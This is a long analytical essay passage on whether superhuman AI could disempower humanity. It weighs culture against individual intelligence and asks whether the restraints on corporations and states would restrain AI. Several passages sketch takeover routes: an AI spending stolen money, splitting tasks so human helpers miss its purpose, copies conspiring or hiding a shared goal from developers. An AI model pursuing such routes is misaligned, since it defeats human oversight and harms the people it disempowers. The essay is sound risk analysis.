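Freitas-Groff was most surprised that AI's expected share of resources came out so much higher than the risk of extinction. The arithmetic means for fifty years are 15.7 percent for control and 3.75 percent for extinction. His geometric mean for control, 25.8 percent, is probably a mistake, and it is the source of the 26 percent in his headline range. The same method gives 0.83 percent for ten years and 3.3 percent with no time limit, and the fifty-year figure should lie between them. In the same set of tables, 25.8 is also the ten-year mean for AI's share of the economy, so the figure may have come from the wrong cell.

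The correction lowers the estimate for control, but it is still higher than the estimate for extinction. Even 0.83 percent is about 26 times the corresponding 0.032 percent for extinction. Both averages also give a higher estimate for control than for extinction at ten years and with no time limit.

The species class on its own seems to be an exception, with 5.99 percent for control and 6.69 percent for extinction. Most of this difference arises because Freitas-Groff gives the computational clock half the weight for control but about three quarters for extinction. With three quarters for both, control would be 9 percent. The geometric mean would still be lower for control than for extinction, because some of his estimates for control are tiny. People and their livestock make up only 0.016 percent of all living matter, most of which is plants, and he also divides that figure by the number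 of apes or primates.

AI's expected share of resources should be at least as large as the probability of extinction, because an AI that killed everyone would presumably control whatever people had left behind. The size of the gap is more informative, but it depends on a broad definition of control. For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses the chance that a major invention transforms society, which is 13.7 percent, but writing and the steam engine transformed society without controlling anything. For today's AI, he uses the share of work that machines could do, regardless of who gives the instructions.

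He expects the risk of disempowerment to lie between his figures for extinction and control. The extinction figure is a sound lower limit, but the control figure is a less reliable upper limit because it is an expected share rather than a probability. An expected share of 15.7 percent could mean that AI is certain to control 15.7 percent of everything, or that it has a 15.7 percent chance of controlling everything and otherwise controls nothing. The chance that AI controls at least half can't be more than twice 15.7 percent, or 31.4 percent, since the expected share would otherwise be higher. But a much smaller share could be enough for disempowerment, so the risk of disempowerment could be higher than 31.4 percent.

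## Whether human dominance came from individual intelligence or from shared culture

Almost all of Freitas-Groff's average for extinction comes from comparing superhuman AI with humans as a newly intelligent species. What that comparison implies depends on why humans became so powerful. One explanation is that each human is more intelligent than each chimpanzee or mammoth, in which case an AI more intelligent than any human should be able to gain power as humans did. The other is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. If culture explains human power, a forecast should depend on how much of humanity's knowledge an AI can use, how well AI systems learn from one another, and what society allows them to do, rather than on how one AI's intelligence compares with one person's.

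### The case for culture

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Henrich (2016) argues that intelligence alone doesn't explain how humans live in so many habitats with few genetic adaptations to any particular one. People also depend on what they learn from earlier generations, and he uses cases of lost explorers to show this. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers couldn't fish or hunt well enough to feed themselves, so they lived on fish from the locals and on nardoo, a fern that the locals made into flour. Burke and Wills had watched the locals make it, but they probably missed the steps that make nardoo safe to eat in quantity, and both men died that winter.

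Individual intelligence can even be a disadvantage. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. A clever cook might notice that the bitterness disappears early and skip the remaining steps. But amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years, so a cook who follows tradition will have a healthier family.

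Grace applies this point to AI with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's intelligence, including that of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Differences in power are much smaller within one society, and geniuses today live much as other people do. Grace infers that an AI twice as intelligent as any human could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, but would not have technology twice as good.

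She thinks people often confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with help from John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. An AI somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann might shorten such a project, but nobody should expect it to build better weapons alone.

Grace allows an exception. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then society as a whole can't solve it either, and an AI slightly better than the best mathematician surpasses all of society at once. Something like this happened in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Those systems had learned from centuries of published mathematics, so they too depended on culture. But the exception is more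 important than it seemed when Grace wrote about it in 2022. It applies best to problems that one good idea can solve, and much less to projects that also require people to build factories and refine uranium.

### Children and apes

If culture made the difference, young children should be better than apes at learning from others but not at much else. The psychologists Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. They chose children too young to have learned writing or arithmetic.

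Each child and ape spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. In the physical tasks they had to keep track of a hidden reward, choose the larger of two quantities or reach something with a stick. In the social tasks they had to copy a solution that an adult had just demonstrated, follow someone's gaze or work out what an adult was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task. These are the average percentages of correct responses:

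| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and perceptions | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and were far ahead on the social ones, as the cultural explanation predicts. But each average depends heavily on one task. Social learning had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. In the one physical trial with the stick, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded and only 23 percent of the children did. Without that trial, the children lead by about 16 points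 on causality and 5 points on the physical tasks overall.

Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better on causality tasks when they didn't have to handle a tool. They concede that humans may be special in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. That would be a general mental ability, which would put their results closer to the view they set out to refute.

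In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object to this kind of comparison in general, including the 2007 experiment. The children came from ordinary homes, where people had pointed at things for them since birth, while the apes came from institutions and took the tests in cages. The researchers also recruited the two groups differently. Any of these differences could affect the scores, so the results can't show that evolution explains the gap. In another experiment, the only two apes raised by people in human surroundings did about as well as children at following a pointing finger to a hidden object. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers and were bolder than the children towards new people and objects, so shyness is an unlikely explanation.

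This criticism weakens the claim that humans evolved special social skills, but it does little to support the view that individual intelligence explains human dominance. If an ape does better after growing up among people, its upbringing matters a great deal, and culture reaches each new generation through upbringing.

The age difference supports the other side more. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a toddler who already matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee at physical reasoning will probably overtake it. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute the later lead to what children learn from others, but children's brains also keep developing, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

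The test may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and got largely the same results as for apes, which have much bigger brains. Ravens also performed about as well as great apes on an adapted version, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees are therefore weak evidence that their physical reasoning is equally good.

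### The case for individual cognition

Culture also needs minds that can support it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains but would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. In this example, communication and individual intelligence depend on each other, and no amount of communication can make up for too little intelligence.

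*The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), a largely sympathetic review of Henrich's book, raises a related problem. Henrich says that humans have special abilities for learning from others, but he never explains how those abilities work in the mind. Some of his main examples, such as learning from older or more successful individuals, also occur in other animals. Young rats about to eat their first solid food look for a feeding adult and eat the same thing. Rats have not built up a culture like the human one, so this kind of learning can't be enough to produce one.

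Computer models of cultural evolution support the idea that individual intelligence and shared culture work together. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020) simulates populations whose members refine existing solutions, recombine them or do both. These strategies performed about equally well on simple tasks, but populations did best on hard tasks when their members were highly intelligent but mostly recombined what others already knew. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a model in which social learning never takes hold among individuals of very low ability, because their neighbours' behaviour is too unreliable to be worth copying. These models show how intelligence could be necessary for culture, but their results depend on what the researchers assumed about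 learning.

Yudkowsky also argues from the size of the human brain, which is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If further thinking were of little use, a mutation that let the brain do the same thinking with less energy would result in selection for a smaller brain. The saved energy could then go elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. But brains grew during human evolution, so more thinking must have remained useful. He expects that an AI could likewise gain a great deal from more computing power or better algorithms.

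However, early humans with bigger brains might have invented more, or they might have remembered more of what others taught them, and the growth of the brain doesn't show which. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* presents a model in which brains grow because social learning gives them more to store. On this account, natural selection did favour better individual brains, but largely because they helped people learn from their culture.

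Yudkowsky accepts that population size and language explain part of the human lead. Any share of the credit for nuclear weapons that goes to a large population or to writing can't also go to bigger brains. He still expects better minds to matter more than additional minds, because no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one human. That comparison is less informative about AI than about chimpanzees, since nobody knows whether improving on a human mind would open up as many new possibilities as improving on a chimpanzee's did.

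### Whether the change from ape to human could happen again

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2021. In a write-up of his position, Ngo lists three important differences between humans and chimpanzees: humans have bigger brains, they have small adaptations of motivation and attention that help them learn from others (such as babies' interest in speech and mimicry), and they grow up in a rich culture. Ngo doubts that the underlying method of thinking changed much, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and there was little time for a redesign to evolve. In his view, chimpanzees have some general intelligence, but nothing in their evolution directed it towards technology.

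If Ngo is right, part of the human leap was a one-time gain. Human ancestors went from almost no accumulated culture to a great deal, whereas AI systems train on human language from the beginning, so later systems can't repeat a leap that earlier ones have already made. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo says he once found it fairly convincing that AI would shoot ahead because humans did, until he looked more closely at what had happened to humans.

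Yudkowsky replied that AI will have advantages humans lacked. He said that human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas people could run more and more of an AI and connect the parts, which he described as "communication between humans, but squared". Ngo answered that it was quite hard at the time to give a finished neural network more computing power while it was running. His answer is weaker now that developers run teams of AI agents on a single task, as Anthropic did with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

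Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that culture was the last threshold. Because human history contained at least one threshold, he expects the history of AI to contain others that nobody has foreseen. Ngo thinks there will be few, because people will fill in for whatever AI can't yet do. He argues that AI systems will work alongside humans throughout, whereas early humans had no other intelligent species from which to learn culture gradually.

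The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo's write-up, suggested that such a threshold might arise because making slightly fewer mistakes could have large effects on work that requires many correct steps. If an AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes a chain of 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. An AI that had failed at most long projects could therefore begin to complete them after a seemingly minor improvement, without any change in its culture.

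It is also unclear how much humans have already gained from sharing knowledge. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1 percent of the way over the threshold, since people can't copy a complete skill from one mind to another or duplicate an Einstein. But the first 1 percent might bring most of the benefit. In a simple version of his example, 100 million people who pool 1 percent of their thinking match a million people working in perfect unison. A thousand AIs that shared everything would have only a thousandth of that pooled thought. They could catch up by being a thousand times as productive or by growing to a million copies, which a developer with enough computers could run. Humans' greater numbers alone therefore offer little lasting protection.

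Recent progress has not settled the argument. Ngo expected AI to surpass humans at proving theorems, programming and much scientific research while remaining far less general than people had assumed. Yudkowsky doubted some of this, but in the same discussion he predicted that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis well before it became a mortal danger. The proof in November 2026 is therefore consistent with both views.

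Even if Ngo is right that AI can't repeat the cultural leap, that removes only one reason to expect a sudden jump. AI systems could still overtake humans steadily, starting from knowledge that humans took thousands of years to acquire. In the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo treats the benefits of faster and bigger brains as a robust intuition.

### Intelligence and power among people

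Grace finds little sign that highly intelligent people have much more power than their neighbours, as they should if individual intelligence brings power. People with an IQ of 130, who score higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are somewhat more intelligent than the people they represent, but the two groups' intelligence overlaps a great deal. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, has no noticeable influence on world affairs.

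Sweden has unusually complete evidence on business leaders because its army used to test nearly all young men. *Are CEOs Born Leaders* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2014) used the results to compare almost every male chief executive with other men on cognitive ability, height, and non-cognitive ability, which covers traits such as emotional stability and persistence. Large-company chief executives were in the top 5 percent for the three traits combined, but in the top 0.2 percent for pay. The traits explained less than a quarter of the pay gap between these executives and the general population.

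Cognitive ability alone set chief executives apart even less. Roberto (2015), in *are ceos smarter than rest of us*, reports that large-company chief executives scored in the top 17 percent, about the same as doctors and lawyers. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an IQ of about 114. If pay depended on intelligence alone, men paid as much as these chief executives would have an IQ of about 143. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred male managers who had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive but did not get such a job during the seven-year study. Adams and colleagues found that, compared with people in other highly skilled professions, chief executives stood out most for their non-cognitive ability.

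Intelligence helps people reach the top, but luck, ambition, contacts and other advantages also matter. A chief executive can hire engineers and lawyers who are more intelligent than he is, and they normally work for a salary without taking over the company. This is encouraging for people who plan to employ superhuman AI, but those engineers and lawyers need the salary, and any one of them who tried to seize control would face many people of similar ability.

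A more serious problem is that all these studies compare humans with other humans. Circumstances may largely determine which of two people with similar intelligence does better, but we can't infer from this how a far more intelligent AI would do. Even the earnings figures can't be extrapolated very far. If 30 additional IQ points bring at most $18,500 a year, a linear extrapolation would give someone 300 points above average at most another $185,000, which wouldn't make them a threat to humanity. But nobody has data showing that the relationship stays linear over that range. IQ also ranks people against one another, so a score of 400 has no clear meaning.

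Grace replies that the human range isn't so narrow. In chess, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst, while she puts the gap between amateur play and random moves at between 400 and 2,800 points. Computers took about forty years to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and beating the world champion in 1997. Yudkowsky also concedes that the range is somewhat wider than he once thought, because Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone.

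But chess ratings measure years of practice as well as intelligence, and a grandmaster has no particular power outside chess. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that human minds can't differ very much at the top, since all humans belong to one interbreeding species. The studies of earnings and careers therefore make it doubtful that an AI slightly more intelligent than its owners would soon control them. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that could invent, persuade and plan in ways that no human can.

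### What AI inherits and what it lacks

A language model is trained on much of what humans have written, including science, law, engineering manuals and accounts of how people gained power. The Stone Age genius is therefore a poor model for it. Grace guesses that AI systems would easily outdo people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, which would put them in an even better position to compete than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. Her point about culture challenges the usual explanation of why AI would be powerful more than the conclusion that it would be.

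AI systems can also pass on what they know with less loss. Training a surgeon takes years, and much of the teacher's skill is lost when the teacher retires. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, along with everything it has learned. This could matter a great deal if accuracy is what allows culture to accumulate. In the model described in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, cumulative culture arose under a wide range of conditions only when learners acquired more than 85 percent of what their teachers knew, and even then only if social learning was already common. If most individuals began by learning alone, the threshold was close to 100 percent. The paper acknowledges that its model may make social learning too difficult, but an exact copy would meet even the higher threshold.

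Copying a model is easier, however, than combining what two copies learn from a month on different jobs. The copies can write notes for each other, or developers can train a new model on both copies' records, but notes leave things out, as human textbooks do, and training takes time and money. So AI systems can produce identical experts very quickly, but they don't automatically have a culture that improves.

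Some knowledge also never gets written down. Grace points out that a factory can contain the work of many engineers in a form that even its owner couldn't describe. People absorb other knowledge by copying habits and working beside experts. An AI that had read every description of a craft could still miss something essential, as Burke and Wills did after seeing the locals make flour from nardoo. This disadvantage may not last, because robots could practise physical skills, cameras could record experts at work, and employees could tell an AI what it had got wrong.

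The power that people get from society also depends on their place in it. A brilliant person who couldn't own property, sign a contract, vote or draw a salary would find it hard to accumulate wealth. AI systems are in roughly that position, and their owners receive the money from their work. Grace expects AI systems to contribute most of their discoveries to the stock of technology that everyone uses, much as a household sells its labour instead of founding a rival civilisation. Humans with access to that technology would also become more capable, which would narrow the gap between them and AI systems.

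This is a reason to doubt that a moderately superhuman AI would gradually gain power lawfully, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that breaks the law. Such an AI could spend stolen money without legal title to it, and could pay or persuade people to act on its behalf. People may also give AI systems more authority for convenience. A company that lets an AI agent manage a budget and sign contracts has given it much of the practical power of owning property, without any change in the law.

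### Evidence that could decide the matter

Researchers could test the importance of culture by comparing a group of AI agents with a single agent on a project lasting months, with the same total computing power for each. The group would consist of many copies of a weaker model with a shared library of notes, while the single agent would use a much stronger model. If the group kept building on its own discoveries and overtook the single agent, that would strengthen the case that numbers and sharing matter. If no number of weaker copies could keep up, Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees would be more plausible.

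A second experiment would hold culture fixed and vary individual ability. Developers could train small and large models on the same writings, all from before an important discovery, and see which models could make that discovery. If only the largest model succeeded, that would be evidence for individual ability. If even the largest failed until it could read what later scientists had found, that would be evidence for culture. The developers would have to remove every hint of the discovery from the training text, which is difficult with millions of documents.

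Tests of tacit knowledge and legal standing would need to take place outside the computer. To test tacit knowledge, an AI could direct inexperienced workers in a trade it had only read about, and their results could be compared with those of a similar group directed by an experienced foreman. To test legal standing, companies could compare equally capable agents with and without their own budgets. If the agents without budgets achieved nearly as much by persuading people to spend money for them, withholding property from AI would be a weak safeguard.

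## Whether what restrains corporations would restrain superhuman AI

Companies have the legal standing that AI systems lack. They own property, sign contracts and employ people cleverer than their directors, yet none has taken over the world. Grace uses that record to argue that the standard case for AI catastrophe proves too much, but she considers three ways in which corporations may differ from superhuman AI. They consist of humans, they may not be smart enough, and they may not be coherent enough. Corporations are also restrained from outside by rival firms, courts, and the workers and customers every company needs. If any of these features or restraints explains why humanity has survived corporations, but would not apply to superhuman AI, the record offers little reassurance.

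### Employees who might refuse

A company can do only what enough of its people are willing to do. Arbital grants that some corporations have acted psychopathically towards the outside world, but points out that even a tobacco company consists of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. A corporate plan that ended in human extinction would need the cooperation of thousands of directors, employees and shareholders, who need air and food like everyone else and would die too, while an AI's plan might not need anyone's consent. Humanity's survival alongside corporations is therefore weak evidence that it would survive superhuman AI.

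Employees are a much weaker safeguard when the victims are other people. Cigarette makers had no trouble finding staff for decades after doctors linked smoking to cancer, because the deaths came slowly and far from the office. Disempowerment might also come slowly, and the people who helped bring it about might be well paid.

An AI that still needed human workers would face some of the same resistance that corporations do. It would need laboratory technicians and delivery drivers, and some of them might refuse or call the police. But it could divide the work so that none of them knew its purpose, just as smugglers use couriers who don't know what they are carrying.

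### Why a company can design an aircraft but not win at Go

Whether corporations are smart enough to be dangerous depends on the task. Boeing's best airliner is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone, because the work can be divided. Once the wing team and the electronics team have agreed on weights and dimensions, each can work for months without consulting the other. The board game Go can't be divided this way, because the value of a stone in one corner depends on the rest of the board. A hundred people who each understand one part of the board are no substitute for a player who understands all of it. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could pick its strongest player, but it would probably not play far above that person's level, and it would lose to the world champion.

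Something close to this experiment took place in chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the leading player, played one game over the internet against a team that anyone could join and that chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The World played much better than a crowd of amateurs, though. Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Anatoly Karpov, by contrast, had easily beaten an online vote three years earlier. The World had young chess stars as advisers, a discussion forum and chess computers. One adviser, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected suggestions and refutations in one tree of analysis, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Good organisation made the group far stronger than a bare vote, but not stronger than the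 best individual, who also had a couple of advisers.

Even when a task doesn't divide, a company can ask many people for ideas and use the best one. Suppose that the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the company always recognises the best idea. The expected quality of that idea then grows like this:

| People asked | Expected quality of the best idea |
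|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 8 billion | 164 |

In the model, going from one person to a hundred adds 25 points to the best idea's score, but going from a thousand people to the whole of humanity adds only 32. An AI whose ordinary ideas scored 170 would usually beat the best idea of everyone alive. The model also overestimates companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers may not recognise the best one. When the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, a professional commentator thought its most famous move was a mistake, and a committee of strong players would probably have rejected it.

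AI agents that work in teams face a similar limit. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same tools and total computing power. On financial analysis, which divides well, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. These teams shared a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a company that hires more staff gains brainpower, so the losses may overstate the harm from teamwork. But when a task needs one big mind, an AI developer can try to build a bigger one, which no company can do with its employees.

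### Experiments on collective intelligence

Collective intelligence is the ability of an organised group to solve problems that its members could not solve alone. If better organisation could raise it without limit, corporations might become superhuman at strategy as well as at building aircraft. Psychologists have looked for a general factor of collective intelligence, the group equivalent of IQ, by giving small groups several tasks, such as logic puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. If the factor exists, groups that do well on one task should tend to do well on the others.

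In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues found strong support for collective intelligence across 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, ahead of its members' individual skill. That suggests a company could become generally smarter without hiring smarter people.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) is much more doubtful. It examined 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Anita Woolley. Woolley led the team that proposed the factor and also worked on the analysis by Riedl and colleagues. She and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, but all the independent attempts failed partly or completely. The factor's correlation with performance on other tasks was 0.26, so it accounted for only about 7 percent of the differences between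 groups on those tasks. *High-performing teams* cites another review, which found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as numerical reasoning. Planning, creativity and conflict, which are all important in corporate strategy, seemed to need several separate abilities.

Dividing a task helps in some of these experiments. The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* describes work by Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and colleagues, who varied how many parts a task had and how much the parts depended on one another. Teams were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. So a group can do well even when the parts of a task depend on one another, although working efficiently is different from finding an answer that no member could have found.

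The groups that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had two to six members, and tests of this kind usually last no more than an hour or two. Such tests can't show what a firm with 100,000 employees and decades of accumulated procedures could achieve. The record of actual companies is better evidence, and Arbital judges that most companies are strategically dumber than their smartest employee.

### Speed, self-improvement and shared purpose

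Arbital compares corporations with a hypothetical superintelligence property by property. These are the main differences:

| Property | Corporations | What a superintelligence could have |
|---|---|---|
| Work that divides well | Far beyond any individual | The same, with copies in place of staff |
| Work that needs one mind | About as good as the best employee | Far beyond the best human |
| Speed of a single decision | No faster than a person | Much faster than a person |
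| Strategy | Outsiders can often see a better plan | Plans that no human has imagined |
| Improving its own thinking | Very little, since employees' brains stay the same | Changes to its own algorithms |
| Shared purpose | Members pull in different directions | Copies that cooperate perfectly |

The last column describes what is possible for the most capable AI, and an AI only slightly better than the best humans might have few of these advantages. But speed could matter early. Companies react slowly enough that even slow governments can often catch up with them, whereas an AI could do as much work as a company and still respond in seconds.

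The last row concerns Grace's third difference, coherence. An executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison, or neglect a competitor because he would rather play golf. Few companies use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Arbital suggests this may be because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Companies therefore seek money and survival only some of the time, and a plan to seize power would probably leak or stall.

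AI might not be more coherent than a corporation. Copies of one model start with the same tendencies, but people give them different instructions, and two copies working for opposing law firms will argue against each other. They would act as one agent only if they shared a goal that took priority over their assignments. Developers can look for such a goal, though it may be hard to find if the copies have a reason to hide it.

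### Rivals and would-be usurpers

One reply to Grace is that developers won't stop at AI slightly better than the best humans. People want to cure every disease and to outdo competitors who also use AI, so they will keep building stronger systems until some could disempower humanity. Corporations can't grow stronger in the same way, because each contains only a small part of humanity and adding more people makes it harder to coordinate. On this argument, their good record isn't evidence against the danger from AI.

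The reply's weakness is that it holds the rest of the world fixed. An AI that could take over the world of 2022 might have no chance against a later world with better security and many other AI systems. A modern soldier has far more firepower than a medieval one but cannot conquer a city alone, because other soldiers have the same weapons. He would need accomplices, and people who are ready to betray their government may also betray each other, which is why many coups fail.

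This check works only when all sides have similar power. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, although they had help from local allies and a civil war. Corporations generally face rivals of equal size, as well as governments and trading partners that think at the same speed, but an AI might not. Arbital describes a scenario in which the leading project is two months ahead of the next. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people would do nearly 17 years of thinking in that time.

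Copies of an AI might also find it easier to conspire than corporate officers do, because each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. But they would have to plot through channels that developers can read, and an AI that reported the plot might win more trust and resources from people than it could expect from the plotters. Training AI systems to cooperate could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on whether they cooperate mainly with people or with one another.

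### Law and personal liability

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, complained that corporations had "neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned" (quoted in Halari's review of William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy*). But their managers can be punished. If a company murdered a rival's chief executive, the shareholders would collect most of the profit, while the managers who arranged it would go to prison. Personal liability works because the people who decide for a company want things that the company can't give back to them, such as their freedom.

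An AI has no managers inside it to imprison. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks the legal comparison with corporations fails because courts can ultimately trace a company's decisions to people, whereas an AI's actions may be opaque even to its builders. If the law made a self-driving car a legal person, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, even though the car owns nothing. Chesterman would rather require people to keep AI systems traceable, oversee them closely and set money aside for the harm they might do.

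That approach still restrains developers and owners, who can lose their money or their freedom, but it restrains the AI only as far as they control it. Speed makes that control harder. Anthropic warns that current institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough, and it expects agents to take over some institutions completely where agents are faster or cheaper.

AI systems may also come to run part of the legal system. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to make contracts and go to court, and to write, interpret and enforce laws. Companies already hire lobbyists who draft bills, but human legislators vote on them and human judges apply them. If AI did those jobs too, a law against AI misconduct might be only as reliable as the AI enforcing it.

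### A company with an army, and states with nuclear weapons

The East India Company escaped most of these restraints. It began as a firm trading with Asia, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Open's *The First Predator* says that within a few years 250 company clerks, backed by 20,000 locally recruited soldiers, became the effective rulers of the province. The company's headquarters was a London office five windows wide, according to a Lowy Institute review. By 1803 its army had grown to 260,000 men. National Geographic reports that this was twice the size of Britain's standing army, and that the company accounted for almost half of Britain's trade at its height.

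The East India Company drove its French and Dutch rivals out of India, and British courts and ministers were months away by sea. But it depended on its workers, since most of its soldiers were Indian, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. In 1857 many of them mutinied. The British put down the revolt and killed some 100,000 Indians. The government then took over the company's territory and army, and the company soon ceased to exist.

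A stronger state did eventually restrain the East India Company, but only after about a century, and Indians remained disempowered because one foreign ruler replaced another. The case also weakens the argument that an AI would be harmless because it has no body. A few hundred clerks ruled Bengal by paying other people to fight for them, and an AI with money could try the same.

Most of the millions of other companies never had the opportunity to do the same, because governments don't let them keep armies. The peaceful record of corporations largely shows how companies behave under the supervision of something more powerful, so it is a poor guide to how superhuman AI would behave without such supervision.

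Governments have no such supervisor. The largest are more powerful than any corporation, and they have fought world wars and built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, some of which they apparently came close to using. Some companies might well have built nuclear weapons too if governments had allowed it. An account of what the most powerful artificial agents do should therefore include states, because leaving them out makes such agents look too safe.

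Including governments gives reasons for reassurance as well as concern. Governments have not caused human extinction, none has ruled everyone, and even the most oppressive have eventually fallen or changed. But the reasons for this may not apply to AI. Dictators die, their heirs quarrel, and their soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI needn't age, and it could replace the soldiers. States are also safer than an uncontrolled AI would be because they consist of people, and many of them must answer to voters.

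### Why institutions need people

Dependence on workers and customers may be the most important restraint, because it works even when nobody intends it. A bakery pleases its customers to earn their money and treats its bakers tolerably so that they keep coming to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this idea to whole societies. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they depend on human labour and thought. Nobody has yet seen how institutions behave without that dependence.

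Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens, depend less on those citizens and often listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, a government could similarly live on taxes from AI companies. It could also use AI for its police and army, which would remove the risk that officers refuse an order.

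This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country may fear falling behind its neighbours. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. If wages disappeared, most households would lose much of their influence as both workers and buyers. Companies that had gained from the change could then spend money lobbying against any attempt to reverse it.

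Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a state income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. This outcome could plausibly end in extinction, but it requires governments to let people starve in a very rich economy, which is a much stronger assumption than people losing influence.

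The oil states show that the danger is real but not inevitable. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work, but governments court them because they vote. If other groups without jobs can keep their influence in the same way, losing work need not disempower them. But retired people live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves, and AI systems would have no such reason to protect people who had stopped being useful.

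*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI progress instead stalled while a tenth of essential jobs still required people, those workers could strike, and institutions would have to keep them content.

Legal ownership might protect people even if progress continued. A family with shares in AI companies would receive dividends without working, and people already live well among states and companies that know far more than they do. But shareholders who can't understand what a company is doing rely on others to honour their claim to it. People could legally own nearly everything and still find it increasingly hard to get what they wanted.

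### Organisations made of AI agents

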